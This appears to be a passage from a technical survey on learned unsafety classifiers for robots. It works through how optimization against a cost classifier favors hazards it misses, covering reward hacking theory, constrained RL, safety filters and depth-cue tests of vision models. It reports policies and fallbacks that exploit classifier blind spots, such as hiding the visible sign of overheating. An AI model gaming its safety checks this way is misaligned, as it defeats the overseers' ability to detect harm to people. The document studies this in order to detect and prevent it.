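With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly classifies the detours and the visible hazards, so its accuracy is 95%. With λ = 2 and β = 0.2, the exponents for the safe detour, the visible hazard and the missed hazard are 1, −4 and 3.5, which give factors of 2.72, 0.018 and 33.1. Multiplying these by the initial shares gives 1.087, 0.010 and 1.656, which add up to 2.753. Dividing each product by this sum shows that the policy takes the safe detour 39.5% of the time, the visible hazard 0.4% and the missed hazard 60.1%.

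Average predicted cost fell from 0.54 to 0.10, while the true hazard rate went from 60% to 60.5%. The classifier has not changed, but it is right only 40% of the time on the new policy's behavior.

The classifier still helped. The same training with λ = 0 produces visible hazards 91.6% of the time and hazards of either kind 96.7% of the time. By the measure of Miller and colleagues, which compares the outcome with and without the classifier, it improved the outcome by 36 percentage points. But an engineer who watched only the predicted cost would think the hazard had almost disappeared.

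A heavier penalty does not fix this, because λ again cancels when two behaviors have the same predicted cost:

$$\frac{p_\beta(\text{missed})}{p_\beta(\text{detour})}=\frac{0.05}{0.40}\,e^{(0.9-0.4)/\beta}$$

Raising λ from 2 to 20 removes the last visible hazards but leaves missed hazards at 60.4%. The strength of optimization matters much more than λ, as the next table shows for λ = 2.

| β | Safe detour | Visible hazard | Missed hazard | Predicted cost | True hazard rate |
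|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 0.54 | 60.0% |
| 1.0 | 58.4% | 29.5% | 12.0% | 0.34 | 41.6% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 0.20 | 34.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.5% | 0.4% | 60.1% | 0.10 | 60.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0.10 | 94.9% |

Training makes the arm safer at first, because both the detour and the missed hazard replace visible hazards. The true hazard rate reaches its minimum of about 34% near β = 0.49. After that, few visible hazards are left to replace, and the missed hazard increasingly replaces the detour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where more optimization starts to reduce the true reward the "hacking threshold". Predicted cost falls both before and after this threshold, so it doesn't show where the threshold is.

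This kind of selection does not require training. Suppose a planner draws 20 candidate motions from the untrained policy and executes the one with the highest r − 2ĉ. It picks a missed hazard whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that picking the best of N samples increases any behavior that is common enough among the highest-scoring samples.

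### Why a cost differs from a reward

With a fixed λ, predicted cost is simply a negative part of the reward, and a lower score is always worth something. A cost budget works differently. Drop the divergence penalty and require average predicted cost to be at most 0.2. The visible hazard earns the most reward but costs 0.9, so the policy can use it only in a mixture with something that costs less. The missed hazard costs 0.1 and earns more than twice as much as the detour. If x is the share of missed hazards, the budget requires

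$$0.1x+0.9(1-x)=0.2,\qquad x=0.875$$

The best policy is therefore 87.5% missed hazard and 12.5% visible hazard. It meets the budget exactly, earns 0.9125 and is hazardous every time.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) interprets the multiplier λ as the price of violating the constraint. In the example, λ settles at 0.125, the value at which the two hazards are equally attractive. If the missed hazard did not exist, the best policy would take the detour 87.5% of the time and the visible hazard 12.5% of the time, with a reward of 0.475 and a λ of 0.75. Missed hazards thus make it seem that safety requires giving up little reward. A policy that exploits a blind spot in the classifier produces a high reward, a satisfied budget and a low multiplier, which are the same results an engineer hopes to see.

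At the optimum, the multiplier λ is zero whenever average cost is below the budget, so the constraint puts no pressure on the policy. This follows from complementary slackness, the standard condition that λ times the gap between average cost and budget is zero. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) includes a proof of this condition.

A reward model that overrates a bad behavior therefore pushes the policy toward it, whereas a cost model that underrates a hazard only fails to discourage it, so something else has to make the hazard attractive. In the example, the task reward does this. If the turned-wrist cut earned 0.3 instead of 0.9, the optimal policy under the budget would never use it, even though the classifier would be just as wrong about it. This limits the risk less than it may seem to, since the shortest cut often does pass close to the hand.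 It doesn't limit the risk at all while the budget is unmet, because the policy then gains from anything that lowers the score.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the same combination of a low cost estimate and an attractive reward, but the low estimate comes from random error instead of a shortcut. Constrained algorithms adjust the policy to reduce a noisy estimate of future cost, which favors states whose cost is underestimated. Dangerous states then look safe, and the agent explores them for their possible reward.

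A policy can also keep its learned cost within the limit while its true cost exceeds it, even when the learned cost correctly ranks hazardous trajectories as worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots to reach targets while avoiding obstacles. The cost was learned from comparisons between trajectories and from labels marking trajectories as safe or unsafe. When it was fitted with a standard method, the trained policy's true cost averaged 26.97 against a limit of 20 on one task and 50.78 against 40 on another. Policies trained on the true cost averaged 20.70 and 38.25. Li and colleagues attribute the excess to rare trajectories in which one collision leads to many more. The learned cost ranked these trajectories as worse but understated how much worse, so its average was too low.

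Training the same method with a stricter limit lowered true cost but sacrificed some performance. In the arm example, a stricter limit does not help. Tightening the budget from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of missed hazards from 87.5% to 100%, and every run is still hazardous. An engineer who can measure true hazards could use this difference as a test. If tightening the budget lowers predicted cost but not the measured hazard rate, the classifier probably cannot detect the remaining hazards, and rescaling its scores will not help.

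### Filters and their fallback policies

A safety filter added after training leaves the task policy unchanged, so the hazards it misses occur as often as they would without the filter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how far an engineer can limit these misses. The filter scores a proposed action from a compressed representation of the camera image, so no classifier can distinguish two physical states that have the same representation. The engineer sets the threshold using the scores of hazards kept out of training, so that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the classifier is poor, but the filter then refuses more safe actions.

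The bound assumes that the hazards in use come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. Before training, the classifier misses 5 in every 60 of the arm's hazards (8.3%), so a filter calibrated on them can satisfy δ = 10%. If the engineer then trains the policy against the same score with λ = 2 and β = 0.2, the classifier misses 99.4% of hazards, and the filter accepts nearly every hazard. Recalibrating on the new hazards restores the bound, but only by lowering the threshold to 0.1, where the filter also refuses the safe detour.

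The fallback policy can bring selection back in. A fixed retreat like Safe-Guard's cannot adapt to the classifier, but other filters learn their fallback. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, use a filter of this kind:

$$Q(z,a)=\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\,\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\bigr\},\qquad a^{\text{safe}}=\begin{cases}a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(z,a^{\text{task}})>\varepsilon\\ \arg\max_a Q(z,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

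Here z is the representation of the current situation, z′ is the one that follows action a, and ℓ(z) is the output of a failure classifier, where higher means safer. Q is the lowest classifier output the robot will encounter from now on if it acts as well as it can. When the task policy's action scores too low, the fallback takes the action with the highest Q. This search has no budget limit and no competing task reward, so the fallback can select a hazard the classifier misses even if that hazard brings no task reward.

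Kim and colleagues built a simulation in which this happened. A vehicle starts on a hot plate and must drive off before its temperature passes a limit. In the color images it looks burnt only after it leaves the plate, while an infrared camera shows its temperature throughout. They recorded 4,000 trajectories of random driving, trained a model of the environment and a failure classifier on them, and then trained the fallback inside the model. With both cameras, the fallback accelerated off the plate before the vehicle overheated. With the color camera alone, it stopped and stayed on the plate, where the vehicle overheated without ever looking burnt in the images.

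This classifier judged danger, not task success, and the fallback's behavior fits the definition of correlate manipulation because it kept the visible sign of overheating from appearing while the overheating continued. This problem was hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures. In the paper's evaluation of the color-only classifier, 28.5% of all cases were overheated, and overheated cases that the classifier called safe made up only 1.3% of all cases. The simulation was designed to hide the temperature, so it shows that a fallback can behave this way but not how often real ones do.

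### What theory proves about imperfect proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a substitute objective, or proxy, is unsafe to optimize. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

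$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy J₁ is hackable with respect to the true objective J₂ if some change of policy raises J₁ but lowers J₂. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it is not hackable, because the robot can never score higher by cleaning fewer rooms.

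That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but when policies can vary continuously, almost no proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a region in which every action probability can shift slightly in any direction, then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the set identically or one of them is constant on it. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, they increase in different directions, so a small change to some policy in the region raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also contain open sets.

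For finite sets of policies, however, they prove that a true reward always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this theorem to require that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. This excludes sets of only two policies, whose visit frequencies always lie on one line. If one of the two has a higher true reward, any proxy that ranks them in the same order is equivalent to the true reward.

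With a fixed penalty weight, r − λĉ is an ordinary reward function, so the open-set theorem applies to it. Some policy change therefore improves this penalized score and worsens the real objective, r − λc, where c is the true cost, unless the two functions rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. But the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it does not establish that training will find such a change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if no training run would move from one to the other.

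*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies language models trained with a checker that accepts or rejects answers. It distinguishes a growing share of wrongly accepted answers, which can occur while correctness also rises, from hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, which occurs only once correctness falls while acceptance rises. If we take the hazard rate as the true measure, the arm's training counts as hacking only after β drops below about 0.49, although missed hazards have by then grown from 5% to 23%.

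Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning only as a possible alternative to maximizing a reward. Their definition does not carry over to it directly, because hackability depends on how two functions rank policies, while a budget limits the level of cost. Suppose a classifier always outputs half the true cost. It ranks policies perfectly, so the predicted and true costs form an unhackable pair, yet a predicted budget of 0.2 permits a true cost of 0.4. A classifier whose only errors are false alarms, as in the guarantee of Chirra and colleagues, keeps policies within the true budget but may misrank many of them, which makes it hackable. An engineer with a budget needs to know that training cannot produce a policy that meets the predicted budget but exceeds the true one, and unhackability does not guarantee this.

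*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the other theoretical result. As Luo and colleagues summarize it, low prediction error in a learned reward does not guarantee low *regret*, which is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one.

If missed hazards make up 0.1% of initial behavior in the arm example and visible hazards make up 59.9%, the classifier is 99.9% accurate. With a budget of 0.2 and no divergence penalty, missed hazards still make up 87.5% of the best policy's behavior, because that result doesn't depend on the initial shares. With the penalty at β = 0.2 and λ = 2, they grow only to 2.9%. Higher accuracy therefore improves safety greatly, but only when optimization is limited.

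Regret in task reward is also an incomplete measure for a constrained problem, because it ignores how far a policy exceeds its budget. With a budget of 0.2 on *true* cost, the best policy takes the detour 80% of the time and earns 0.52. The policy that exploits the classifier earns 0.9125, so its regret is negative. A result for unsafety classifiers would have to bound both how much reward the policy loses and how far it exceeds the budget on true cost.

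### Selecting a missed hazard and discovering one

The reweighting formula only multiplies probabilities, so a behavior that starts at zero stays at zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a matching rule for single training steps. The average level of a trait in a model's outputs changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each output's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait between generations. In a small test with 8,192 possible prompt–action pairs, a trait that the reward ignored became more common when it accompanied good actions. When no pair had the trait, it could not change. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a yes-or-no behavior also depends on its initial probability p, and is proportional to p(1 − p).

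Neural policies seldom give any motion zero probability, so in practice it matters whether training ever samples the motion. If the arm turns its wrist far enough to hide the hand once in a million episodes, a training run of 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of including an example. Moving entirely onto a behavior with initial probability p also adds a divergence penalty of β ln(1/p). For p of one in a million and β = 0.2, the penalty is about 2.8, which is larger than the missed hazard's advantage of 0.5 over the detour.

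Training can still produce hazards that were absent from the initial policy. Luo and colleagues describe the formula as a first-order approximation when the whole network is trained, because fine-tuning also creates new behavior. This could plausibly happen gradually. If the initial policy occasionally turns its wrist by a few degrees, which lowers the score slightly, training makes those small turns more common. Random variation then includes somewhat larger turns, which training also favors, so the policy can reach the full turn even if it never made one initially. A network also uses the same weights in many situations, so an update that encourages turning in one scene may encourage it in scenes where the arm never turned before.

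Engineers can check before training whether optimization would select for hazards the classifier misses. They run the initial policy, identify its hazardous runs with an independent sensor, and compare the mean r − λĉ of the runs the classifier missed with the mean of all runs. In the example the means are 0.7 and −0.325, so the check would predict that missed hazards grow, even though the classifier looked 95% accurate. The check cannot predict whether the policy will discover new hazards that the classifier misses, because those are not in the data yet. To find them, engineers have to measure true hazards repeatedly during training. This is especially important for controllers that start from scratch, such as the fallback in the hot-plate simulation, which had no initial policy to stay close to.

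## Image tests of the cues used to judge distance and danger

A policy can exploit a cue only if the classifier relies on it. The most direct way to find out is to change the cue in an image and leave the physical situation alone. Let ĉ(g, x) be the score of an image in which the gap between blade and hand is g and the cue has the value x. The test compares two differences:

$$\hat c(g,x')-\hat c(g,x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat c(g',x)-\hat c(g,x)$$

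The left expression changes only the cue, so it should be close to zero, while the right one changes only the gap and should be large. Ordinary photographs don't show either effect because the gap and the cue tend to change together.

Most tests of this kind have examined models that judge distance rather than danger, either depth-estimation networks or vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The results still matter for the cutting arm, because its classifier has to infer the distance between blade and hand from similar cues. But none of these experiments involved training a policy against the model, so they are evidence only that models use correlates of distance.

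### A depth network that ignored size

MonoDepth is a network that estimates the distance of every point in a single image. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon studied a version trained on KITTI, a collection of street scenes from a camera fixed to a car. A vehicle farther down the road looks smaller, and the point where it touches the road appears higher in the image. Either cue is enough to calculate its distance Z:

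$$Z=\frac{f}{h}H\qquad\text{or}\qquad Z=\frac{f}{y}Y$$

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the vehicle's real height, and h is its height in the image. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the center of the image the vehicle meets the road. The first formula requires knowing the object's real height, while the second works for any object but assumes a flat road and a level camera.

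Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of some images and pasted them into others, at simulated distances of up to three times the original. When size and position changed together, as they would on a real road, the network's distance estimates stayed close to the true values. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed it, though they were slightly too high and varied more. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same.

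On a flat road, ignoring an object's size can still give the right distance, because a shrunken car whose wheels stay at the same point in the image would be a small car at the same distance. Vertical position becomes a shortcut feature when the camera tilts, which moves every object up or down in the image without moving it in the world.

A network could correct for camera tilt by finding the horizon. To test this, van Dijk and de Croon compared the true horizon in 1,892 images with the horizon implied by the network's depth map. The regression slope was 0.60, where 1 would mean full correction and 0 would mean none. They then cropped images at different heights to imitate tilts of two to three degrees either way, and got a slope of 0.71. The estimated distances to obstacles also changed with the tilt.

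For example, if a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is 1.65 m above the ground and an obstacle meets the ground 120 pixels below the image center, the second formula gives a distance of 720 × 1.65 / 120 = 9.9 m. If the camera tilts down by about 1.6 degrees, the obstacle moves up in the image and y falls to 100 pixels. Without a correction for tilt, the estimate rises to 11.9 m, although the obstacle has not moved.

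If we treat the measured slopes as the share of the shift that the network corrects, the estimated distance is 10.4 m for a slope of 0.71 and 10.6 m for 0.60. A filter that brakes for anything within 10 m would brake before the camera tilts down but not after, even with this partial correction. Tilting the camera up makes objects seem closer and causes false alarms. A policy that controls its own camera and is penalized for a high unsafety score has a reason to tilt it down.

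The network also needed a strong edge where an object meets the ground. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a refrigerator and a dog into street scenes, the depth map showed flat road where the objects stood. Adding a dark shadow underneath made the network detect them, though the detected refrigerator ended at the line between its two doors. A car reduced to its bottom and side edges still appeared almost whole in the depth map, while a car without its bottom edge appeared as two thin objects. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, which probably explains why the network depends on one.

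These edge results come from a few example images. The color test was larger, and the network tolerated some changes well. False colors raised its average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.128, but painting every object in one flat average color raised it to 0.244. Van Dijk and de Croon point out that all these results come from one network and one dataset.

### Vision-language models when size and height mislead

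Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on eleven models from five families. They rendered rooms containing two simple objects and asked which was closer to the camera. In one set of 500 scenes, the closer object was both larger and lower in the image, as it usually is in photographs. In another, the closer object was smaller, and vertical position gave no information about distance. In a third, the closer object was higher in the image, and size was uninformative. They also selected photographs of real rooms in which the same cues agreed or disagreed with a depth sensor. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

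| Model | Renders: cues agree | Size misleads | Height misleads | Photos: cues agree | Size misleads | Height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 50.2% | 42.8% | 89.2% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2% | 34.6% | 45.0% | 89.2% | 75.6% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 86.2% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 63.2% |
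| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6% | 32.6% | 46.8% | 86.9% | 64.1% | 52.8% |

An accuracy of 7.4% is much worse than guessing, so the model nearly always picked the object that the misleading cue favored. Misleading vertical position lowered accuracy more than misleading size did in eight of the eleven models. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one when size was misleading.

The rendered scenes are a somewhat unfair test, since an object can hang in mid-air and the models have probably seen few rooms like that. The photographs avoid this problem. Accuracy still falls on the photographs for every model in the table, though by less, partly because the conflicts are milder.

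The models' internal representations often contained the right answer. Zou and Marttinen fitted a simple linear classifier to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations of the two objects. In the rendered scenes where height was misleading, the classifier recovered the correct order 99.0% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly 42.8% of the time. Telling the model not to use the misleading cues lowered its accuracy to 36.0%. If unsafety classifiers behave the same way, a sharper camera may not help much, because the network can encode the distance and still base its score on something else.

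Training may favor vertical position because it often predicts distance in photographs. In the photographs that Zou and Marttinen drew on, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, found the same regularity in benchmarks used to measure spatial understanding. In one of them, EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in 976 depth questions and lower in 129, and the difference was too small to classify in the rest, so the rule "higher means farther" is right in 88% of the cases it can decide.

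More training data did not reliably reduce reliance on the cue. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on two million spatial reasoning examples. Its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% on questions that fit the rule but fell from 32.6% to 24.0% on the exceptions. Its overall benchmark score still improved because exceptions are rare. Another model, NVILA-Lite-2B, improved on both kinds of question with the same amount of data.

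Photographs that break the rule could be harder for other reasons, such as clutter. To control for this, Min and colleagues rendered a tunnel in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling, so that an object can move up or down in the image while its depth stays fixed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B without the extra training averaged a correctness score of 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.948 and 0.880. It seems to depend little on height in the tunnel, yet its accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench dropped from 73.3% to 41.7% on photographs that break the rule. Part of that drop may reflect harder photographs, but a good result in one set of renders doesn't guarantee the same elsewhere.

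### Whether newer models still use these cues

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on rendered scenes with five kinds of statement: that one object is closer than another, is taller than another, touches another, lies between two others, or would fit through the gap between two others. For each kind, a simple measurement in the image gives the right answer in exactly half the cases. The *shortcut gap* is a model's accuracy when that measurement is right minus its accuracy when the measurement is wrong.

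In one scene, a cube looks wider than the gap between two other objects, at 132 pixels against 60, because it is closer to the camera. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit. All three models answered that it would not. When given a map of the same scene from above, all three answered that it would.

On the scenes of medium difficulty, the gap was 21 percentage points for Opus 5.5, 25 for Gemini and 35 for GPT-5.5. A gap doesn't prove that a model uses the cue, because scenes with misleading cues might be harder in other ways. For two relations, "between" and "touching", Dan could not separate these explanations. For "fits", the gaps were still 24, 29 and 56 points for the same three models after adjusting for clutter, occlusion and other kinds of difficulty.

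A robot arm may hit something if it wrongly judges a gap wide enough, whereas the opposite error wastes time. When an object was too wide for the gap but looked narrow enough, Opus 5.5 was right 83% of the time, GPT-5.5 47% and Gemini 43%, with 30 scenes each. Contact was even harder to judge when a third object hid it, and Opus 5.5 recognized only 10% of those contacts.

These models ran with little reasoning. With more reasoning, the "fits" gap for Opus 5.5 fell from 32 points to 10, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on misleading "fits" scenes rose from 33% to 57%. Supplying each object's position in the image and its distance from the camera as text also removed most of the "fits" gap. With exact ground coordinates and definitions, the models answered at least 99% of all questions correctly. So they can reason about the layout, but they make errors when they infer it from the picture, mostly because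 they underestimate depth along the line of sight. One simulated policy also learned to fool a learned judge in this direction.

Newer models still use some, but not all, of these cues. Apparent size had almost no effect when the three models in Dan's test judged which of two objects was closer. Vertical position could not mislead them in that test's renders because the lower object was always closer. On photographs where the lower object was farther away, their accuracy was 10 to 22 points worse.

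There is less evidence about newer networks that only estimate depth. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) compared five of them under changes of camera and scene. All five had a higher average error when the camera rolled sideways than when it panned or tilted, so camera orientation still affects them. But this comparison does not separate the effects of size and vertical position, so it does not show whether the five networks share MonoDepth's preference.

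### Depth models and visual illusions

A printed photograph contains the usual depth cues even though the paper is flat. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested depth models on 617 frames from 72 real scenes containing printed pictures, videos playing on screens and scenes painted on flat surfaces. A laser-based depth camera recorded the true distances. The researchers scored the models on *disparity*, which is how far a point shifts between the views of two side-by-side cameras and is larger for closer points.

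Models that use a single image did badly. Even after Yao and colleagues used the true distances to correct each model's overall scale, Depth Pro's disparity was off by more than five pixels at 24.7% of points and Metric3D's at 40.4%, compared with 3.0% for RAFT-Stereo, which matches points between two cameras. Some of this advantage may come from training, because they fine-tuned models on illusion images before the test and don't make clear which of the compared models were included. VGGT, a large network that can combine several views, was still off by more than five pixels at 37.2% of points, which suggests that extra views help only if the network relies on the geometry between them.

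Using two cameras to estimate distance introduces other errors. On a separate dataset with glass and shiny objects, RAFT-Stereo's disparity was off by more than two pixels at 67.8% of points on transparent surfaces and 13.1% of points elsewhere.

Glass also shows how training data can determine which surface a model measures distance to. *One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects images in which the closer of two points depends on whether depth is measured to a glass pane or to the background behind it. The large version of Depth Anything V2 gave the answer that was correct for the pane in 65.3% of these cases. A variant tuned on indoor scenes did so in 69.6%, and one tuned on outdoor scenes in 36.2%. Both surfaces are real, but a robot arm can hit the pane. An engineer who builds a collision classifier on such a model may unknowingly build in a bias toward the background.

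These results show that a model can be accurate on ordinary scenes and still respond to the appearance of depth when the actual depth differs, though they do not isolate the effects of size or vertical position. An unsafety classifier with this flaw could raise a false alarm over a video of a hand on a screen, or miss the hazard of a glass door.

### Occlusion maps of safety filters

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several existing image networks to build safety filters like the one in the hot-plate simulation. They then made *occlusion maps* to see which parts of the image affected a filter's safety score. To make a map, they covered one small square of the image with black or white, recorded how much the score changed, and repeated this across the whole image.

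The maps come from one task, in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. When an obstacle was directly ahead, only the filters built on the DINO-CLS and VC1 networks responded mainly to it. The VC1 filter responded more to the top of the obstacle than to the side facing the car. The maps suggest that the other filters based their scores on less relevant parts of the scene, but the researchers judged the maps by eye and did not count how often this happened.

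An occlusion map gives weaker evidence than a test that changes a cue, because it shows where a model is sensitive but not which property of that region matters. Suppose one classifier for the cutting arm measures the gap between blade and hand, and another only checks whether the hand is on the left of the image. If a gray square covers the hand, both scores drop, and the two maps look the same. If the camera turns so that the hand appears on the right while the gap stays fixed, only the second score drops. A classifier can therefore rely entirely on a shortcut and still produce a map that highlights the hand.

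Covering part of an image with a square also creates an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the square rather than what it hides. If two regions carry the same information, such as a hand and its shadow, covering either one alone may leave the score unchanged, even though the classifier depends on both.

The maps were also a poor guide to safety in the same paper. In the driving task, with fine-tuned image networks, the filter built on DINO-CLS averaged 30.7 steps in a hazard per episode. The filter built on ResNet, which was not one of the two networks with a well-placed map, averaged 19.7, and the average without a filter was 61.1. The car reached its goal much less often with either filter, so caution may account for some of the difference.

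### Lighting, clothing and pose

The closest physical counterpart to a cue test comes from car safety. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 cars toward a pedestrian dummy at 25 mph in the dark. The dummy always crossed at a right angle to the car's path. Only its clothing, the road lighting and, in some runs, the headlight beam changed, so the hazard was the same each time. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams for two of the cars.

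| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognize a walking person. More light also made some results worse. The Honda slowed by 95% for the dummy in white at 10 lux, but by only 62% at 20 lux. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one run, so such failures are not inevitable. An AAA test of four cars, reported by the AASHTO Journal, also found mixed performance with high-visibility clothing.

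Production cars missed these hazards, but a shortcut in a learned classifier may not be the cause. IIHS tested whole cars and did not describe their sensors or software. The strips may have caused an error in a neural network, dazzled a camera, or triggered a hand-written rule that rejected the detection.

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested a known detector on 500 well-lit examples of people. They darkened each example in steps and added the noise that the camera's sensor would produce in weaker light, keeping everything else in the image the same. As the average light recorded fell from 1,000 to 10 electrons per pixel, the detector's mean average precision fell from 30% to 10% or less, and below 3.5 electrons per pixel it detected no one.

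This had not shown up in the original test photographs, where the detector performed about equally well at every light level. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in those photographs were darker than 100 electrons per pixel. These cases were too rare to affect the result, just as rare exceptions to "higher means farther" barely affect a benchmark score.

Darkness differs from the other cues because it removes information from the image. An image of a person in near-total darkness may contain nothing for a model to detect, whereas a model misled by a tilted camera still receives a clear image. A policy that casts a shadow over a hand could cause the same missed hazard as a tilted camera, but a better classifier would fix only the error caused by the tilt. Heat and some other hazards may not be visible in a color image even in good light.

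There are few controlled tests of lighting and even fewer of pose. Neither IIHS nor Pais and colleagues varied the person's posture independently of other factors. A test for the cutting arm could use photographs of a hand at a fixed distance from the blade with the worker's elbow high, low and out of view, then repeat the series with the hand farther away. The robot's arm needs the same kind of test, because it appears in many of the images the classifier scores and its pose is a cue the policy controls directly.

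## Robot experiments in which the hazard was not visible

Image tests show which features a model responds to, but not how a robot behaves when its safety depends on those features. In work posted in October 2025 and since revised, Kim and colleagues ran two experiments with a real robot arm, in addition to the simulation in which a vehicle stayed on a hot plate until it overheated. The arm had to keep a pan of wax from overheating in one experiment and avoid spilling rice from a bottle in the other. Both experiments used an unsafety classifier rather than a judge of task success.

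When the robot has only a color camera, the wax task has an *estimation gap* and the rice task has a *prediction gap*. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell from its observations whether the hazard is present now. In a prediction gap, the robot can observe the hazard once it has happened but cannot foresee it from its observations.

### Wax on a hot plate

The robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the hazard is a temperature above 72°C. A color camera cannot measure temperature, but it can show melted wax, which often accompanies overheating. The robot also has an infrared camera on its wrist that registers temperatures from 57 to 77°C. Kim and colleagues used this camera to label the training data automatically, marking a moment as unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 (on a 0-to-1 scale). That threshold corresponds to 72°C if brightness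 rises linearly with temperature across the camera's range, though the paper also gives it as 70°C.

Kim and colleagues trained *world models* on 180 recordings of a person operating the arm remotely and moving the pan only up and down. These networks compress recent observations and actions into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change after each new action. A failure classifier takes these numbers as input, and a negative output again means unsafe. One world model received only color images, and another received color and infrared. Both classifiers were trained on the same infrared labels, so the color-only version learned from good temperature labels without any input that showed temperature.

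Inside each world model, the researchers then trained the same kind of safety filter as in the hot-plate simulation. Its learned fallback policy takes over if the task policy's next action would bring Q, the lowest future classifier output, down to 0.3 or less. In these trials, the task policy kept the pan on the hot plate, so the pan would overheat unless the fallback lifted it.

The fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials with infrared input, but in 3 of 20 with color alone (15%, 95% confidence interval 4% to 39%). Chance variation among trials doesn't explain the difference. The interval doesn't account for differences between training runs, however, because the trials used only one trained filter of each kind, the best checkpoint from its run.

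The color-only filter intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.587, well below the limit of 0.75. The timing varied widely, but late intervention alone does not explain the filter's failure, because the fallback then left the pan where it was. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how.

The world model's prediction errors may explain why. Predicting 16 steps ahead without new observations, the color-only model wrongly forecast overheating in 14.9% of all cases, against 0.4% for the model with infrared. It wrongly forecast safety about as often as the infrared model did (1.8% against 2.0%). In one recording, the color-only model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. If the model forecasts failure with or without lifting, a fallback that chooses the action with the best worst-case output has little basis for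 choosing to lift. Melted wax also stays liquid for a while after it leaves the heat, which may be why the model learned so little from color images about the benefit of lifting.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

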